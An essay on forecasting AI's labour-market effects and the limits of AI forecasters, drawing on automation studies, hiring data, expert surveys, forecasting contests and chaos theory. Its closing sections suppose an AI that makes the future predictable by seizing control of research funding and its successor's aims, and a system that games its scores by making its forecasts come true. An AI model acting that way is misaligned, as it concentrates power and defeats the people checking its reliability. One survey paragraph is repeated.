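At a workshop in Oxford, Carl Benedikt Frey, Michael Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers read official descriptions of the tasks in 70 of the 702 occupations. They chose occupations whose labels they felt sure about. They labelled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. A statistical program then learned how the labels related to nine features of the work, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion,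 and used the pattern to score all 702 occupations.

Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, which it did well. This showed that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) asked experts in AI and robotics and a group of non-experts to classify the same occupations, and the experts considered fewer of them at risk.

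Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs firms would automate, though many people took their 47 per cent as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. The figure covers only what machines could do and the tasks that jobs involve, and they put the timing at "perhaps a decade or two". The US unemployment rate of 4.1 per cent in June 2026 therefore does not refute them. The figure also depends heavily on the cut-off, because an occupation with a score of 0.71 added all of its workers to the total, while one with 0.69 added none.

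Estimates of automation risk also depend on whether researchers score whole occupations or the tasks of individual workers. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, used a survey of individual workers' tasks and put only 9 per cent of American jobs at high risk. The figure was low because people with the same job title do different things, and most of them do at least some work that is hard to automate.

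Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to test than their total. Accountants scored 0.94 for risk of automation and construction labourers 0.88, while people who write application software scored 0.04. Official US surveys counted about 1.1 million accountants and auditors in 2013 and about 1.4 million in 2023. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that young workers have lost ground in some occupations exposed to AI, including software development, while employment has held steady or grown in others, including construction. Frey and Osborne had treated originality as a barrier to automation, but language models became good at writing programs before robots became good at working on building sites.

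A few occupations can't show how accurate the whole ranking was. Telemarketers scored 0.99, and their number has fallen by more than half. But the mistake about programming is important because it comes at the first link, where experts in machine learning misjudged which kinds of work would be hard for machine learning.

### Programming in 2026

Programmers now use AI more heavily than people in most other professions, so their work is the best evidence of how much of a gain in capability reaches the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's internal records and public activity to date each developer's first use of an AI tool. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a developer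 who seemed not to use AI in the current year might have been using it privately.

The study covers three generations of tools. Developers made 40 per cent more commits, or saved sets of changes, with autocomplete, which suggests code as they type. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer on developers who can now do in minutes "what used to take an entire day".

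The gain shrank at each later stage. Developers who used all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but they made only 2.8 times as many commits, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and produced 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions that other people can use).

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people still review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort at the next stage, so extra code is a poor substitute for extra human effort. In the simplest case, with one stage and equal weight on both inputs, 2.8 times as much code would raise output by 24 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by 26 per cent.

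Customers did not use the additional software much either. Since mid-2025, developers have published many more new apps on Apple's App Store and in the Chrome Web Store, with a smaller increase on Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the study covers. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

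To predict employment, a forecaster has to decide which of these numbers to use for output per worker. Suppose that the price falls in proportion and *e* is 0.5. If output is measured in commits, a 2.8-fold gain cuts employment by 40 per cent. If it is measured in releases, a 1.3-fold gain cuts employment by 12 per cent. If *e* is 1.5, employment grows by 67 per cent and 14 per cent respectively.

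Both numbers are imperfect, because commits include work that nobody uses, and releases differ in size and quality. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and they could not see most of the software that companies write for themselves. Matching also can't remove every difference between early adopters and other people. Still, the gap between 180 and 30 per cent is large enough to cast doubt on any forecast based on coding speed alone.

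### Young workers and the rival explanation

Other economists start with changes in employment and then look for the cause. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll provider ADP to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

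Researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the least exposed groups.

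By the same measure, the gap for young workers had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers came mostly from reduced hiring, not dismissals, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with the work.

This age pattern is evidence that AI is the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. Exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The ADP firms are also larger than average, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

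Remote work may explain some of the effects attributed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that offices emptied only a couple of years before ChatGPT appeared, and that both changes affected mostly the same people. Software developers are among the most exposed to both, and electricians are among the least. The rank correlation between the two kinds of exposure is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both ranked occupations in exactly the same order. Researchers who measure only exposure to AI could therefore mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

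Remote work could plausibly make beginners less attractive to employers. A firm hires them partly for what they will be able to do later, and they need a senior colleague's time to learn it. If supervising them remotely takes more of that time, or they learn more slowly at home, an experienced worker becomes the better choice.

Lambert and Schindler compared the explanations using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they looked at AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were juniors. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had offered more remote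 jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors afterwards.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tried Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work on the ADP data. Before any adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only to 15 points. Adjusting instead for the share of workers with a degree reduced it to 9, and adjusting for remote work, education and interest rates together left 8 points, which could be due to chance. The education result is hard to interpret because something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or graduates may do the kind of work AI does best, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

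The two studies also measure different things. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires, and their data end in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. They say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

Government records have not resolved the dispute. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. But the paper describes the fall in hiring as immediate, which casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, also notes that youth unemployment began to rise before AI was in wide use.

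Results from elsewhere are also mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study of job advertisements in 110 economies. Advertisements fell in occupations more exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

Some forecasts about young workers included dates. In May 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates might face the highest graduate unemployment rate in years, even without a recession.

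Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment Among Recent College Graduates*, tested this kind of fear with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compared recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with recent graduates in earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike or rise significantly relative to either of the other two groups. Including people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

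KERA News reports that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.7 per cent in June, compared with 4.1 per cent for all workers. But this gap does not show that graduate unemployment rose suddenly, and the rate is usually high in summer because so many people have just graduated.

The 19 per cent gap can exist without a spike in unemployment. In the ADP data, the more exposed occupations employed 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. An 11 per cent fall in those occupations and a 10 per cent rise in the others reduce the age group's total employment by only about 2 per cent. Many young people seem to have found different work, which may pay less or have little to do with their degrees. Unemployment rates do not measure these changes.

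Fink's worry was too vague to be clearly wrong, and Amodei's forecast runs until 2030. People can check a forecast of the unemployment rate without knowing why the rate changed. A forecast that AI will destroy a certain number of jobs is much harder to score, because economists still disagree about how AI affected employment between 2022 and 2026. Unless they can agree on such effects afterward, nobody can build much of a record of predicting them.

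### The same question in different words

Surveys of experts reveal another problem. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will overtake people. It asks some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces the wording, and others when all occupations will be fully automatable.

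*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Together, the researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey in which researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what machines could do. Respondents were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

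The order of the questions may have influenced the answers. Researchers who got the version about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, including one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may have pictured a surgeon or a priest, while the others pictured test scores. Each researcher answered only one version, so nobody had a chance to notice the contradiction.

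The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations has lasted through several surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which researchers' combined forecast was about 45 years for AI to be able to do every task and about 120 years for every occupation. The forecast for occupations depended partly on how the answers were combined, since the median answer was 100 years.

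Forecasts also changed between surveys. The expected date for AI to be able to do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. These are large revisions for a single year, but the difference due to wording in 2023 was 69 years, about five times the revision to the date for tasks. A forecaster who quoted only one of the questions could therefore make the same experts seem to expect these changes much sooner or much later.

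Neither date is a forecast of employment. Both concern what machines could do and how cheaply, and leave out adoption and demand.

### Which errors better AI could reduce

Many of the errors in these forecasts concerned facts that somebody could have measured. An AI system that observed millions of people at work could replace the 70 hand-made labels with a detailed account of who does what. It could estimate *e* separately for tax returns and divorces by studying how customers responded to past price changes. It could also point out when two of an expert's answers contradict each other.

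Separating the effects of AI from those of remote work would take better data as well as better analysis. If some firms adopted AI but kept everyone in the office, while others went remote without adopting AI, a careful comparison could measure each effect. If the two changes had always happened together, even a superintelligence could not tell their effects apart using hiring records alone. It would have to find other evidence or persuade some firms to join an experiment.

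Other errors come from law, custom and choice. Rost and Stephany studied one such choice in the summer of 2026, with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined that the firm had a lasting need for more entry-level work. The work was randomly described as either standardised, such as maintaining data, or requiring judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers who read about work requiring judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also considered it more important for a person to check the results, by 0.15 points.

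The managers described what they would do in an imaginary case, so the experiment doesn't measure what they will do. It also doesn't show why they wanted people for the harder work. If they feared mistakes, they should change their minds once AI stops making them, and a good forecast of AI's capability would help predict when. If they wanted someone who could answer to a customer, or who might one day run the department, a more accurate system would not be enough.

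Before they read about the imaginary work, the managers also gave their own forecasts. On average, they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both experienced workers and beginners over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. Managers whose revenue was falling, and who expected it to keep falling, were the most pessimistic. Their hiring will depend partly on the German economy, so even a forecaster who knew everything about AI would also have to predict the economy.

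Laws and customs can make forecasting easier for a while, because they usually change slowly. Anyone who assumed in 2016 that hospitals would keep needing radiologists made a better forecast than Hinton. But a legislature can change a rule suddenly. Suppose a country requires a doctor to spend five minutes checking every scan, and its hospitals make 960,000 scans a day. A doctor who works eight hours can check 96 scans, so the country needs 10,000 doctors, however good the software becomes. If the legislature abolishes the rule, it might need none. An excellent forecaster could calculate both numbers and correctly put the chance of abolition at 50 per cent. By some measures, the best single estimate would then be the average, 5,000 doctors, even though neither outcome would require that number.

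## Could the improving systems predict the effects themselves?

AI systems of a later decade might predict effects of AI that nobody can foresee today, because they could draw on far more information about technology, customers and legislatures than any economist can. AI systems already forecast news events and economic statistics, and in 2026 they caught up with some of the best human forecasters.

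### AI forecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that collects probabilities from people and AI systems and scores them as the answers become known. A program generates the test's *dataset questions* from records such as share prices and economic statistics. Its *market questions* come from websites where people forecast or bet on future events.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Market questions are probably harder for AI because many of them concern a single unusual event, while a dataset question mostly requires looking up a long series of figures and working out how often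 it has risen or fallen.

The margins of error overlap, so the result is closer to a tie than a win. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, made this its main objection in *Not So Fast*. Entrants also see the market's current price, which is itself a probability estimate. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price. A system could therefore have tied with the best of them on market questions by copying the price.

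On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament successes to "exhibition results".

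Forecasts of how well AI will forecast have had mixed success. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and expected AI to match superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August. AI reached both milestones about a month early. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in head-to-head contests on Metaculus, professionals widened their lead over a team of the best bots from about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 to about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected the bots to fall further behind. In February, Metaculus (2026) still had its professionals ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

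### From four months to twenty years

The questions in the Metaculus Cup span about four months. Greater skill extends the range of a forecast. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study, led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. But 300 days is less than a year, and competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years.

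A forecaster can also earn a good short-range record by assuming that things will stay as they are. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any four-month period that legislators will rewrite a profession's rules. One forecaster knows this, and another always gives the change a probability of zero. On four-month questions, their expected Brier scores are 0.0196 and 0.0200. A contest would probably not reveal that difference, which is about a fortieth of the 0.017 points by which superforecasters once led the best AI systems. Over twenty years, or 60 such periods, the chance of at least one rewrite is about 70 per cent. On a question covering the full twenty years, the first forecaster's expected score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.70.

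The two could therefore tie in every Metaculus Cup and still differ greatly in long-range accuracy. People would have to wait for long-range questions to resolve to find out which was better. Twenty years is enough time for 60 consecutive rounds of four-month questions but only one round of twenty-year questions.

Forecasters have done worst at predicting AI's own progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which may work poorly when the underlying rate is changing.

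Any forecast about the world after a singularity is also conditional, since it starts with "if a singularity happens". About a year before, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its experts told Astral Codex Ten that asking an AI forecaster to assume very fast progress doesn't help much, because the system raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow.

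These are faults in current systems, and later ones may not have them. Other obstacles would remain even for a much better forecaster.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on forecasts, and their actions can make a forecast more or less accurate. The co-founder of Mantic, an AI forecasting company, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that some customers already use its forecasts when they trade. If they trade on a price forecast, their trades may move the price.

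*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers normally respond to such changes by retraining the model on the new data. But the retrained model changes people's behaviour again, so its data soon go out of date too. Retraining settles only if it reaches a *stable point*, a model that best fits the data its own use produces.

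Suppose an AI system forecasts how many thousand laboratories will adopt a new method. One thousand would adopt it anyway, and each thousand in the forecast persuades another *r* thousand, because scientists want to use what everyone else will be using. Every year the system retrains and takes the latest result as its next forecast, so

next forecast = 1 + *r* × current forecast.

If *r* is 0.5 and the first forecast is 0, the forecasts, in thousands of laboratories, run 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and the error halves each time. A forecast of 2,000 laboratories would be exactly right, although only 1,000 would have adopted the method without a published forecast. If *r* is 1.2, the forecasts run 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on. Although the system learns from its error every year, both the forecasts and the errors keep growing until the world runs out of laboratories.

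Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which retraining converges to a single stable point:

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

*ε* is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. *γ* measures how sharply the error curves upwards away from the model's best setting, and *β* is the most that the slope of the error can change for each unit of change in the model or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the laboratory example, with squared errors, *β* equals *γ* and *ε* equals *r*, so retraining is certain to converge if *r* is below 1.

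If the condition fails, or if the error doesn't curve in the required way, retraining may never settle. Large neural networks generally lack the required curvature, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) found other conditions under which retraining them still settles. Continued learning may therefore make forecasts settle or keep them from settling, depending on how strongly people react to them.

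A more capable system could sometimes predict better by reasoning about the reaction than by waiting to observe it. Suppose scientists avoid crowded topics, so that *r* is −1.2. A forecast of zero leads 1,000 laboratories to adopt the method, and a forecast of 1,000 leads none to adopt it. A system that retrains on each result would therefore alternate between the two forecasts forever. A system that knew *r* could solve *x* = 1 − 1.2*x* and correctly forecast about 455 laboratories on its first attempt.

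But the forecasting system has to know *r*, and *r* has to stay the same. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. After a singularity, many of those reacting to a forecast would be AI systems that had changed since the previous forecast, so the forecasting system might be estimating a reaction that no longer existed.

### Errors that grow

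Even if nobody reacted to a forecast, a tiny error in the starting measurements could ruin it. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly this happens to a ball bouncing among three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap between any two is at least *L* = 5 centimetres. If the ball strikes a disk slightly to one side of the expected spot, the curved surface there faces a slightly different way, and the ball leaves at a different angle. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least

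2*L*/*R* = 5.

Suppose a forecaster knows the ball's position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than a disk's radius, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

The rules of this game are simple and completely known, so a superintelligence would gain nothing by thinking harder about them. Better instruments would help only a little. Measurements accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre let us predict about six bounces, and measurements ten thousand times finer, down to the width of an atom, would add about six more. Beyond that, quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing both the ball's position and its speed precisely enough to predict further. Physicists call systems that magnify small errors in this way *chaotic*. The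 atmosphere is one, and Hindustan Times puts the limit for weather forecasts at about 15 days.

Chaos rules out some forecasts, but AI Impacts notes that the statistics of a chaotic motion may still be predictable. For example, nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a given day in July twenty years from now, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than the January before it.

It is unclear how much of research is like pinball, where tiny differences can change the outcome. In 1982 Marshall and Warren managed to grow a bacterium that causes ulcers only after laboratory staff left the cultures in the incubator over a long Easter weekend. No forecaster could have predicted that accident years ahead. But the bacterium was in patients' stomachs all along, and someone else would probably have found it later. Small accidents may affect who makes a discovery, and when, more than what people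 eventually discover.

### A machine that does the opposite

A forecast can fail even when the forecaster has perfect data and nothing is chaotic. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a machine that reads a forecast of its next output, which must be 0 or 1, and then produces the other number. No forecast the machine reads can be right, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the machine works.

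The forecaster may still be able to predict what will happen. If it is bound to announce 0, it can work out that the machine will produce 1, and it could write this in a sealed envelope, but it can't tell the machine. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox therefore has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. That is reasonable if "predictable" means that somebody could work out the answer, but hospitals and governments need forecasts they can read.

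People sometimes behave like this machine. If a country trains enough doctors only when forecasters say a shortage is more likely than not, both forecasts prove wrong, because predicting a shortage prevents it and predicting no shortage causes one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The best available forecast is ½, with a Brier score of 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing. The laboratory forecast avoided this problem because the number of laboratories changed gradually with the forecast, so one forecast matched the result it produced.

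The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, showed that for any device that answers questions about the universe it belongs to, there is at least one yes-or-no question that it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly. The proof is short:

1. Collect every possible history of the universe in which the device answers "yes" at noon.
2. Before noon, ask the device whether the actual history lies outside this collection.
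3. If it answers "yes" at noon, the history is inside the collection, so the correct answer was "no".
4. If it answers "no", the history is outside, so the correct answer was "yes".

The question amounts to "Will you answer no?" No device can answer it correctly, even with unlimited computing power in a deterministic universe. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, explains that adding a second device to handle that question and a third to choose between them doesn't help, because the three together form a single device with an unanswerable question of its own.

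Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other's answers if each can be set up independently of the other. In a group of such devices, at most one can predict all the rest. This could matter after a singularity if several companies or countries had superintelligences whose plans depended on one another's.

The theorems still allow a great deal of forecasting. They concern guaranteed correctness, so they don't rule out well-calibrated probabilities. Wolpert notes that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want answers to particular questions, and for any single question, some possible device gives the right answer. He adds that a prediction can often account for the effect of people learning it, as the forecast of 455 laboratories did. A superintelligence might therefore predict next year's cancer deaths very well, but it would have more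 trouble predicting a rival trying to outwit it.

### The successor problem

An AI system that could otherwise forecast the world well would still have to allow for its successor. By Vinge's Principle, it could not predict the successor's exact actions, including discoveries that would change later events. The successor would have the same difficulty with the system after it. If each generation is 1.1 times as capable as the last, the hundredth is about 12,500 times as capable as the first, but its successor is still 1.1 times as capable as it is.

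The hundredth generation of systems would have one advantage over people today because it could compare what each earlier generation had forecast about its successor with what happened. People have no such record of being surpassed. The systems' record would be useful as long as each new generation differed from the last in familiar ways, but a new principle of learning could make it misleading.

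The problem would shrink if the systems converged. If their abilities levelled off, a late system would differ little from its successor and could predict it about as well as it predicted itself. Systems may also converge on answers while their abilities still differ. If one generation has correctly proved a theorem, it can be confident that the next will accept the proof. But this covers only what the earlier system already knows, and people today can't tell where abilities would level off or what the systems would have discovered by then.

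A system could also try to predict its successor's effects by running a copy of the successor before releasing it. The copy would need as much computing as the original. At the same speed, simulating the successor's first year would take a year, and on hardware ten times faster it would still take more than five weeks. Someone would have to delay the release until the simulation finished.

The copy also needs a world to act in. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying AI forecasters with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how often the result changes. Nobody can rerun a year of medical research this way, and a simulated hospital could not reveal a side effect that nobody had yet discovered.

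A system might also avoid difficult predictions by controlling what happens. Heninger observes that professional pinball players rarely let the ball bounce among the disks. They catch it with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, so they score well without predicting the chaotic part of the game. Similarly, an AI system that allocated all research money could know which diseases laboratories would study in ten years, because it would have chosen them. It might also design its successor to pursue the same aims, and then forecast results without knowing the successor's methods.

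This is the most promising of the three replies for a system with enough power, but it has limits and drawbacks. The system could decide which drugs to test but not which would work. A rival with comparable power could disrupt its plans. To keep the future predictable, it might have to restrict whatever was hardest to predict, including open-ended research. The future would be predictable mainly to the system, unless it shared its plans.

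### How people could check

Before relying on such forecasts, people would want evidence that they were any good. For short-range questions, that evidence is becoming easy to gather. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. People could therefore collect thousands of AI forecasts and compare them with events. If a calibrated system gave each of 1,000 independent events an 80 per cent probability, between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent of them would usually happen.

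After a singularity, the events might be far from independent. The answers to questions about drug approvals, legal fees and mathematical prizes could all depend on how capable AI had become. A system that misjudged this would be wrong about hundreds of them at once, and a thousand correct answers might likewise reflect one correct guess. According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts explain the recent underestimates of AI progress as one large mistake that affected many questions.

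A powerful system could also score well by making its forecasts come true. People could guard against this by having it seal some forecasts until after the event and keeping it from acting on them, but then nobody could use those forecasts before they were checked.

People could ask for milestones in a twenty-year forecast. A system that predicted cancer deaths would halve in that time could also state how many treatments should pass their trials by the second year and how many hospitals should be using them by the fifth. Missing an early milestone would count against the forecast, but meeting one would support it only up to that point, because the systems in use by the tenth year might be many generations later than the one that made the forecast.
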